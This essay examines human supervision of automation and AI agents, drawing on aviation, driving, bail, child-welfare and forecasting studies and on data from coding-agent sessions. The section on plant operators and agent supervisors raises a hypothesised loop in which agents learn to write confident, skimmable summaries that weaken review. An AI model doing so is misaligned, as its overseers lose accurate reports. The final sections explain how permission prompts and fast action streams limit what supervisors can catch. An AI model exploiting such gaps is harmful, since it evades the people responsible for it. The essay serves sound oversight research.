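The US Air Force has used a different arrangement on its F-16 fighters since 2014, called the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS. It continually compares the jet's projected path with a digital terrain map. If the jet is about to fly into the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up hard, but only at about the last moment when a pull-up will still work.

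The delay is deliberate, because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground or fly close to it for a good reason that the computer can't detect. A system that took over early would ruin their attacks, and they would soon switch it off. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. The pilot can also override the pull-up.

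Suppose a diving jet must begin its recovery by time T to clear the ground, and the pilot needs two seconds to respond. A pilot who recognises the danger at least two seconds before T can recover without help. A pilot who recognises it only one second before T will respond too late, but the computer can still act in time because it responds in a fraction of a second. Safety therefore depends on the pilot's foresight and knowledge of the mission until just before T, and then on the computer's speed.

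In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. The instructor, flying another F-16, saw what was happening and radioed the student to recover. The instructor had recognised the danger but had no way to act on it in time. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

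The arrangement depends on a clear physical limit. The computer can calculate the last safe moment to act from the jet's speed, its ability to climb and the position of the ground. It can wait until that moment whatever the pilot's reason for diving, because no mission requires flying into the ground. MCAS had authority to act on a much more doubtful judgement, based on only one sensor.

### What carries over to other kinds of supervision

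Aviation's good results come from more than individual foresight. Pilots practise known failures in simulators, follow written procedures and fly with a colleague who can catch their mistakes. Manufacturers and regulators revise the procedures after accidents. Some of the skill is harder to write down. According to *Scenario-Based Task Design for Airline Pilot Anticipatory Behaviors*, pilots have mostly learned how to anticipate and adapt through informal exchanges while working together, and these have become rarer as experienced pilots retire.

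A 2025 study for the EU's aviation safety agency examined a proposal to let one airline pilot fly alone at cruising height while the other rests. It concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, partly because the pilots couldn't cross-check each other and the one flying might fall ill or fall asleep. This supports keeping a second person in today's cockpits, but the study didn't measure how much either pilot foresees that a computer would miss.

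A developer supervising an AI agent has few of these supports. The developer may never have seen the agent fail in a particular way and has no checklist for that failure. The Hudson crew had three and a half minutes, enough time to consider landing at two airports or on the river. An agent can delete a folder in less than a second, but it can usually wait for a decision, which an aircraft without engine power cannot do.

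The F-16 arrangement seems the easiest to copy, since an escalation condition can stop the agent just before it deletes the folder. But Auto GCAS has a map of the ground, and the agent's safeguard would have no equivalent until someone specified which folders matter.

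## How watching automation weakens foresight

Experienced drivers and pilots learned to foresee trouble by driving and flying, and most were at the controls when researchers tested them, whereas a person supervising AI mostly watches.

The motorway driver who steers and controls the speed has to keep watching the cars nearby, and so is likely to notice the gap behind the slow truck shrinking. When the car does this work, the driver can usually look away for ten seconds without anything going wrong, and so watches the traffic less. On looking up, the driver sees where the cars are but not how they have been moving, and has to watch for a while before predicting what they will do. Over months, the driver also gets less practice at making these predictions and checking them. As a result, the driver foresees problems later, and also takes longer to respond because the driver's hands and feet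 are no longer at the controls.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge described most of this mechanism in 1983 for the operators of industrial plants. She argued that operators keep in their heads a set of predictions and decisions about the process, rather than a list of readings. These take time to build up. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from the automation doesn't have that time, and acts on very little information.

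Manual control skills also fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. An operator who has only monitored for years may have become a novice again, and has to take over when something is wrong and the task is harder than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later operators would never acquire.

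Automation can also hide the early signs of a problem. If a pipe starts to leak, for example, the controller may open a valve further to keep the pressure steady. The operator sees normal pressure until the valve is fully open, well after the leak began.

Her paper is mainly an argument, and one of the experiments it cites gave mixed results. Pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal flying conditions, which the autopilot was presumably handling for them. But they reported planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because the autopilot left them free to think.

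### Passive watching, vigilance and automation bias

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of the mechanism by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, and then having it fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people do a demanding control task at various levels of automation. People recovered less well from failures when the machine had been carrying out actions for them.

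Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She thought an alarm had to do this job. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit may not apply to busy traffic, which gives a driver plenty to look at. It seems more relevant to an empty motorway, or to an agent's log in which a thousand commands in a row are harmless.

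Even an alert supervisor may also accept a machine's output without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people, including experts, accept wrong suggestions. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. In an experiment described in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people without a suitable incentive to check an AI's recommendations accepted them by default, even when their own judgement would have led to a better result.

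Accepting the output of a machine that is nearly always right can be sensible, since checking takes effort. But it weakens foresight when the supervisor stops looking for signs that a case may be an exception.

### Foresight in partly automated cars

In *Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles*, He, DeGuzman and Donmez tested whether drivers still anticipate when a car does most of the driving. They put 16 experienced drivers and 16 novices in a simulated Level 2 car. The four scenarios came from the research on ordinary driving. In one, the car closed in on a slow truck. Half of each group also had the word-search task on a touchscreen.

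A driver can get ready without overriding the automation, so the researchers counted preparations as well as early actions. Hovering a finger over the automation's off button and moving a foot to the brake both counted as preparations but, as before, only if the driver had looked at a cue.

Each of the 32 drivers faced all four scenarios, making 128 cases. Drivers acted early in 25 cases and prepared but did not act early in another 13. Eleven drivers never did either.

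Experienced drivers had 2.92 times the odds of novices of acting or preparing to act early (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 7.32). The touchscreen task cut the odds by about two-thirds. Neither experience nor the touchscreen task made a statistically significant difference when only early actions were counted, although experience had helped on that measure in an ordinary car. Experience therefore still seemed to help, but mainly by getting drivers ready to intervene, which shortens their response.

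On average, experienced drivers prepared earlier than novices but didn't act earlier, perhaps because they were waiting to see whether the other car would pull out. There were too few cases to test this.

Drivers with the touchscreen first looked at a cue 2.7 seconds later than the others and spent 16 percentage points less of their time looking at cues. Experienced drivers and novices looked at the cues about equally, unlike in an ordinary car. He and colleagues suggest that steering takes up much of a novice's attention, and that the automation freed that attention. If so, experienced drivers may have responded more often because they understood the cues better. They may also have trusted the car less, since they reported being less complacent about everyday automated devices.

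Dengbo He (2020), in *Understanding and Supporting Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles*, compared these drivers with those in the matching experiment on ordinary driving. Among drivers without the touchscreen task, those in the automated car spent more of their time looking at cues and looked for longer at a time. Among drivers with the task, this advantage disappeared, and those in the automated car spent more time looking at the touchscreen than those in the ordinary car. Automation gave people spare attention, which they used for the road only when they had nothing else to do. The advantage may not hold in real driving, because the drives lasted only about five minutes, too short for boredom to set in, and most real drivers have a phone within reach.

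These results probably understate how much the drivers foresaw. The automation could handle every event, and the researchers had asked drivers to intervene only when necessary, so a driver who foresaw an event had good reason to leave it to the car.

An earlier simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson (2009), which He and colleagues summarise, avoids this problem because drivers had to brake themselves. In one scenario, when a traffic light turned from amber to red, people driving manually braked before the car in front did, while people in the automated car braked only after it.

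### Two displays with opposite effects

If drivers miss cues because they are looking elsewhere, a display might bring their attention back. He tested this with 48 drivers, half of them experienced, all of whom had the touchscreen task. Each driver went through eight scenarios, four of which required them to intervene to avoid a crash.

One group had a basic display that showed only whether the automation was on. A second group had bars projected on the windscreen to show how hard the car ahead could brake before the automation could no longer cope. When that happened, the bars turned red and an alarm signalled the driver to take over. A third group had all this and a small map of the surrounding vehicles, with possible conflicts marked.

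| Display | Early actions | Odds of acting or preparing early, compared with the basic display | Smallest gap to the other car when the driver had to intervene, compared with the basic display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Some | – | – |
| Takeover requests and capability | None | About a quarter | 0.27 s longer |
| The same, with surrounding traffic | Some | 2.6 times | 0.55 s longer |

The 16 drivers with requests and capability information took no early action in any of their 128 scenarios. A few prepared but waited for the alarm. As a group, they were slower to look at the cues, and unlike the other groups, they didn't look at the touchscreen less once the cues appeared. They also trusted the automation more and rated it more useful than drivers with the basic display did.

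Yet they kept a longer gap than the basic group when they had to intervene, so the alarm more than made up for their lost foresight. This benefit depended on the alarm never failing. In the scenarios the car could handle alone, where no alarm sounded, their smallest gap was 0.35 seconds shorter than the basic group's. If the alarm had missed a real danger, they would have been worse prepared than drivers who had never had an alarm.

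Adding the traffic map seems to have restored anticipation, mostly through preparation. Early actions alone were not significantly more common with the map than with the basic display. Experience made no significant difference to anticipation in this experiment, though experienced drivers kept a gap 0.37 seconds longer than novices when using the map.

The map may not have improved the driver's own foresight, because the simulator did part of the anticipating by supplying every vehicle's position and marking the likely conflicts. A real car would need other vehicles to send it this information, and could then use it to slow down by itself. Bainbridge raised a similar objection to control-room displays, arguing that if a computer can work out what the readings should be, it can also watch for deviations. A map like this is most useful when the driver knows something that it leaves out.

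### From plant operators to supervisors of agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mistakes become harder to spot because supervisors who can't keep up with an agent fall back on quick judgements, and because delegating the work gives them less practice at looking for evidence and questioning results.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies often train their systems on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may reward agents for writing more of them, and those summaries would make the next review more superficial.

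Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study of developers who treated an AI agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite developers' accounts of tedium and approval fatigue. This evidence suggests that developers check agents' work superficially, but not that supervising agents has made them less able to check it. Showing that would require testing the same developers' unaided skill before and after months of supervision.

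The evidence of declining ability comes from people using AI for other tasks, such as performing colonoscopies and writing essays with a chatbot. The evidence on situation awareness comes largely from studies of older automation, including Endsley and Kiris's experiment. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues support it with research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that flattered them.

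The comparison with older automation is reasonable, because a developer watching a log has much the same job as an operator watching a control panel. But a developer can usually pause the agent and spend half an hour working out what it has done. Bainbridge herself thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a longer plan. This difference makes the task harder to learn, but no one has yet measured how much people improve with practice.

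### The cost of motivating careful checks

Even a supervisor who can check the AI's work may have little reason to. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School analysed this problem for employers, and Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalised their result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. An employer often can't see how carefully someone checks, only whether the final output is correct. If the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything will look almost as good as a careful one.

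Suppose that checking an item costs a reviewer effort worth 50 cents and always reveals any error, and that the employer pays a bonus for each correct item. The check affects the bonus only when the AI has made a mistake, so it is worth the reviewer's while only if

bonus ≥ cost of checking ÷ AI's error rate.

The bonus has to be at least $5 if one item in ten contains an error, and at least $500 if one in 1,000 does. In the second case, the employer has to pay it on practically every item. If an uncaught error costs the employer $10,000, each check at the lower error rate is worth $10 on average. That is 20 times the cost of the reviewer's effort but a fiftieth of the bonus needed to motivate it, so the employer may give up a check that would have been well worth making.

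Yin and colleagues prove that this problem affects every payment rule based only on accuracy. A simple bonus has to grow at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. For more complicated rules, the minimum they prove rises much more slowly, but still without limit.

The model leaves out conscience, professional pride and the fear of dismissal, so real employers may be able to pay less than it predicts. It also doesn't describe a developer who supervises an agent for their own business and would bear the loss of the customer's records. That developer already has an incentive to make any worthwhile check, but a falling error rate still makes each check less likely to find anything.

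The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says employers might respond by putting off using the AI, accepting its occasional failures, or even preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A better option is an AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people then know where to check. Drivers in DeGuzman and colleagues' experiment similarly watched the road more when they knew the automation's limits.

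Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the employer puts a known mistake in one item in 20 and pays $10 for catching it, the reviewer earns an average of 50 cents per check, no matter how rarely the AI fails on its own. Airports use a similar method, projecting images of threats into X-ray scans of baggage to see whether screeners notice them.

Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, or they will look only for the planted ones. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators stop trusting it. That may be less of a problem if reviewers know that some of the errors are planted. *When Thinking Pays Off* tested a different incentive, bonuses that varied with the situation. The bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people spent more mental effort and completed fewer tasks. Some people relied less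 on the AI even when it was clearly better than they were.

### Practice and rotation

Bonuses can motivate operators to monitor a system but can't preserve the skill they need to understand it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise in a simulator if manual control was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most money spent on training, since their operators get the least practice at work.

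Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures for supervisors of agents: regular work without AI, enforced breaks, and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. These proposals are sensible, but they don't include measurements of how much foresight each would preserve.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much practice people need, though with a model and not with data. In the model, people gain skill by working on cases that the AI gets wrong and lose skill with each case they leave to it. Their skill stays constant if the share of cases they work on themselves is

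γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the skill gained from a case the AI gets wrong, and γ is the skill lost for each case left to the AI. Suppose φ is ten times γ. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, people have to work on half of all cases to keep their skill. If it fails in 1%, they have to work on 91%, and the employer loses most of the benefit of having the AI. For radiology, the paper's own estimate is more than nine cases in ten.

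This result depends on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. The paper also includes a version in which actively checking a correct answer builds some skill. If it builds half as much as working on a case the AI got wrong, the share in the second example falls from 91% to about 17%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people work through the case themselves or merely approve the answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which is one way to make them work through the case. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

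## What people know that the machine does not

People's foresight fades when they stop practising, but contextual judgement can need only one remembered fact, such as what the developer knows is in the folder.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, even if it has always predicted the man's evenings better than the observer has. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to take into account.

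Meehl had reviewed studies in which simple formulas mostly predicted people's behaviour at least as well as trained clinicians did, and he didn't mean the broken-leg example as a defence of intuition. In 1989 he and two colleagues warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. A broken leg is an unusually good reason for an exception, because anyone can check it and it is almost enough by itself to decide the prediction. If the observer had noticed only that the man looked tired at lunch, the formula would still be the better guide.

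### When an override helps

Overriding a machine's decision adds value only if the person has relevant information that the machine lacks and overrides only where that information applies.

Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 90% of them right, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Before the person looks at a case, the odds are nine to one that the machine is right. Overriding it is worthwhile only if the person's evidence is more than nine times as likely to appear when the machine is wrong as when it is right. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the evidence has to be more than 99 times as likely. A broken leg is strong enough evidence to justify an override in either case, but a hunch seldom is, even when the machine is right only 90% of the time.

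Suppose a machine that is right 90% of the time makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. In 20 of those 100 cases, the supervisor knows a decisive fact. The supervisor also has hunches that the machine is wrong in other cases, and one hunch in four is correct.

| What the supervisor overrides | Errors corrected | Good decisions spoiled | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 900 |
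| The 20 cases with a decisive fact | 20 | 0 | 920 |
| Those 20 and 40 hunches | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Those 20 and 80 hunches | 40 | 60 | 880 |

The hunches do contain some information. The machine is wrong in a quarter of the cases where the supervisor has a hunch, compared with about 8% of all the cases where the supervisor has no decisive fact. But acting on hunches spoils three good decisions for every error corrected, so acting on 40 of them cancels the entire gain from acting on the 20 facts. The supervisor would do better to treat a hunch as a reason to look for a fact.

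People also misjudge how much of their information is new to the AI system. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person and an AI system that draw on some of the same sources. The more their sources overlap, the less each can add to the other, but people tend to treat the two opinions as independent. For example, a sales planner who sees that last month's sales were poor may lower a forecast that already accounts for them.

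### Adjusting sales forecasts

Many companies let planners adjust a computer's sales forecasts, so researchers can compare thousands of overrides with actual sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examines more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. The computers extrapolated from past sales, but the planners also knew about coming promotions, the weather forecast and their customers' situation, so they had many chances to spot a fact that would make the computer's forecast wrong.

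In three of the four companies, planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often did harm. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that making a large change takes some nerve, so planners usually have reliable information when they make one. Planners made many of the small changes in response to random movements in the sales graph, or to show that they were doing their job.

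*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues on the same companies, reports that the manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. More than a third of their upward changes were in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute to optimism. Overall, the planners reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If the manufacturers had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the error would have fallen by over 20 points.

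The measure probably exaggerates this contrast, because a forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. Even so, the pattern resembles the example above, in which a person makes so many poor overrides that they cancel most of the gain from the good ones.

The software was also weak. Some companies gave it only three years of sales data, and sometimes only the last six months, so part of the planners' contribution may have been to make up for this.

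### Child-welfare workers and a faulty risk score

A software fault in Allegheny County, around Pittsburgh, tested whether people notice when a machine is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20 for risk. The fault fed wrong values into the tool, often zeros, so some scores were too low or too high.

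De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their choices, as social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases that the tool had scored too low, but in only 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

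Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the tool flagged a case for mandatory investigation, they needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

The workers could hear the call, which the tool could not. They could also look up the correct values in the county's records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and training probably explain the result, but a study of past decisions can't separate the two. The study also compares the workers with the score the tool should have given. It therefore shows that people can catch a faulty tool, but not that they predict better than a working one. Most of the errors in the scores were small.

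*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence that such a tool and its users can complement each other. In a randomised trial with 4,681 participants or cases, giving child-protection workers an algorithm's support reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that they shifted their attention to information that complemented the algorithm's. Grimon and Mills also calculate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, but this result comes from a simulation, not the trial itself.

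### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail judges have done much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in which 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommended release or detention based on the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

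A lenient judge sees more misconduct because more defendants are free to commit it, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, they compared those 80 with the 80 the algorithm rated as the lowest risks. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but they could estimate it from similar defendants whom other judges had released, because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

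On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm.

The better judges were no more experienced than the others. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information outside that data. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, although they could learn almost nothing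 about the next case from that arrest. Angelova and colleagues consider this evidence about the judges' reasons only suggestive.

The hotline workers and the bail judges both had information that the machine lacked, but most of the judges used it badly. Letting every judge override the machine would therefore have made bail decisions worse in this city, while letting only the best judges do so would have improved them. To pick those judges, a court has to record how each judge's overrides turn out, because it can't rely on seniority.

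### Combinations of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54).

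One of the experiments shows both patterns, with the same set-up and AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the machine. That is Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation, though they didn't test it. If they are right, a person's overrides become less useful as the AI becomes better than that person at the task.

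Those experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of generative AI that AI agents keep up to date (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Its October 2026 version drew on 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

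The newer experiments had better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the condition that people should override the AI selectively, since a person who handles only the part they know best has fewer chances to make the rest worse.

Neither meta-analysis mainly tests broken-leg cases, in which the person knows a relevant fact that the machine does not. In the experiment in the table, the person and the machine judged the same review or photograph, so the person had no extra information to contribute. Such experiments show how well people can recognize a machine's errors when both have the same evidence.

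People can sometimes improve on a machine's judgment even when they know nothing it doesn't, because they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, since their errors partly cancelled out. The best results came from several doctors and several systems together, which is a different arrangement from one supervisor making the final decision.

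### When the machine can read the files

Much of the private information in these studies was private only because nobody had given it to the machine. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing began. The report might mention that the defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness, but the algorithm used only certain items, such as age and previous arrests. An AI system that reads ordinary language could use the whole report.

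In sales forecasting, developers are already giving machines the knowledge that planners used to supply. *ReasonCast* (2026) combines past sales with information about future promotions, holidays and price changes. *TimeHF 2.0* (2026) lets staff describe a campaign in plain language, including its start date and when they expect demand to peak, and adjusts the forecast to match. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), an AI agent takes over the planner's job of revising the computer's first forecast and must support each revision with evidence.

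Access to a fact doesn't ensure that a machine uses it well. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) asked language models to pick out unreasonable sales forecasts. The models had most trouble detecting forecasts that showed no rise for an upcoming promotion, even though sales had risen during past ones. They had all the information they needed, and this is exactly the kind of error a company would want a reviewer to catch. *JudgeCast* (2026), which uses a language model to adjust forecasts, reports failures that Fildes and Goodwin would recognise, including changes in the wrong direction and changes to forecasts that were already good.

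The Allegheny County tool had access to the correct values in the county's records, but it read many of them as zeros. Workers caught some of the resulting errors because they looked at the records separately. Checking the same facts independently can therefore be useful even when the person knows nothing that the machine couldn't find out.

An agent might now discover what the developer knows about the folder. If the company lets it search old emails, it may find one saying that the folder holds the only copy of the customer's records. The developer already remembers this, while the agent has to think of searching for it. But the developer may remember only a few such folders out of a thousand, and an agent told to search for each folder's name before deleting it could check them all.

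Some facts will be unavailable to the agent because nobody has written them down. For example, a customer may have said on the phone an hour ago that they need the old records for a court case. A company may also deliberately withhold staff files or legal advice from its agents. But the supervisor's advantage depends on what the company records and shares, so it can shrink quickly even if the AI does not improve.

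### Expertise in directing a coding agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides some evidence on what people's knowledge still adds to a capable agent. It analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, while the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work.

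An AI classifier used each session to rate the person's expertise in the task, not their skill at programming. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can count as an expert if they tell the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notice the case it handles wrongly. The figures below allow for differences in the type and value of the task, the month, the subject and whether the person worked in software.

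| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed and left with no code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the benefit came between novice and intermediate, so working knowledge of the subject seems nearly as useful as mastery. Training in software mattered less. There was firm evidence of success in about 30% of sessions for people in software jobs and 26% for people in other jobs.

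This suggests that knowing the subject still helped people direct an agent in early 2026. But the classifier judged expertise partly by how precise the person's instructions were and by who corrected whom, so a session that is going well may make its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the finished work, and it left out sessions that ran without a person taking part. It didn't measure how the agent would have done alone, so the study can't show how much of the experts' success came from facts the agent could have found itself.

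Anthropic points out that if expertise helps less over time, models may be starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. The analysis ends in April 2026, before the strongest current models came out, so it can't show whether this has begun.

### Facts and aims

The agent could look up some of what the accountant tells it, such as which bookkeeping rules apply. But the accountant also tells it how large a discrepancy is worth investigating, which is a judgment that depends on what the company cares about.

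The retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's study shows how easily people mistake a stocking decision for a sales forecast. The researchers first judged the planners' upward adjustments as forecasts, and by that measure the adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the planners were often not trying to predict sales. If the computer forecast sales of 500, they might enter 550 to avoid running out of stock.

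A standard formula from inventory theory separates the fact from the aim. A shop that wants to minimise its expected costs should hold enough stock for the chance of running out to equal

cost of an unsold item ÷ (cost of an unsold item + cost of a missed sale).

If an unsold item costs £1 and a missed sale costs £9, the chance of running out should be 10%. A machine can estimate how likely each level of demand is, probably better than the planners can, and it can look up what an unsold item costs. But the cost of a missed sale depends partly on how much the company minds disappointing a customer, which the managers have to decide. In this case they never had, so an agent reading the company's files would have learned what the planners usually did, but not what the company wanted.

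Angelova and colleagues' method similarly separates a value judgment from a prediction. How many defendants to release depends partly on how much risk the public should accept in return for people's liberty, while which defendants are most likely to offend is a question of fact. The researchers compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, so they tested only the judges' predictions, not their leniency. In child welfare, De-Arteaga and colleagues note that workers must weigh risk along with other factors, such as the resources available and any recent investigation, so a worker who drops a high-risk case may still fully accept the score.

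An override doesn't show which kind of disagreement caused it. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes that medical AI systems learn from doctors' overrides, treating each as evidence of what the doctor prefers for that patient. Doctors override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study, so these systems would have many examples. But if many doctors resemble the bail judges, a system that copies every override would also learn their mistakes. It would also need a record of the doctor's reason for each override and of what happened to the patient.

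An agent can often infer people's aims from what they have written and done, and may get better at it. But guessing well what a company wants doesn't give the agent the authority to choose when people in the company disagree. Suppose the agent correctly finds that the folder holds the customer's only records. The sales team wants to keep them in case the customer returns, and the privacy officer wants them deleted. More searching won't resolve the disagreement, so someone responsible for both sales and privacy has to decide.

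## Supervising AI agents while they act

Knowing what is in the folder helps only if the developer can stop the agent before it deletes the files. A developer can supervise a coding agent in four ways, which differ in how much time they leave to intervene and how much they reveal.

| Method | Time the person has | What the person can see |
|---|---|---|
| Approving single commands | As long as they like, because the agent waits | The text of the next command, but often not what it will do |
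| Watching the stream of actions | A few seconds for each action | Commands and the agent's comments as they scroll past |
| Interrupting | Until the harmful action takes effect | Whatever they have noticed so far |
| Reviewing the result | As long as they like, but after the agent has acted | The changed code, but not every effect of the commands |

A person watching an agent work has little time to judge each action. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds early that year. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, reports a median of only about 20 seconds for Claude Code. The agents in its data took about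 nine actions for each message from a user. A developer who needs 30 seconds to judge one action would still be judging the first when a 20-second turn ended. But one turn in 1,000 lasted 55 minutes or more, well beyond the half-hour limit in Mackworth's vigilance experiments.

In a survey of 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). About a third had stepped in because the agent was about to change a file it shouldn't, and about a third because it was about to run a risky command. Only these last two reasons clearly involve acting before harm occurs.

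### What a permission prompt leaves out

Approving commands one at a time removes the time pressure, but the developer still has to judge each command from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script, and the prompt doesn't show that code. Among 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. Another cause, in 80 reports, was users letting the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

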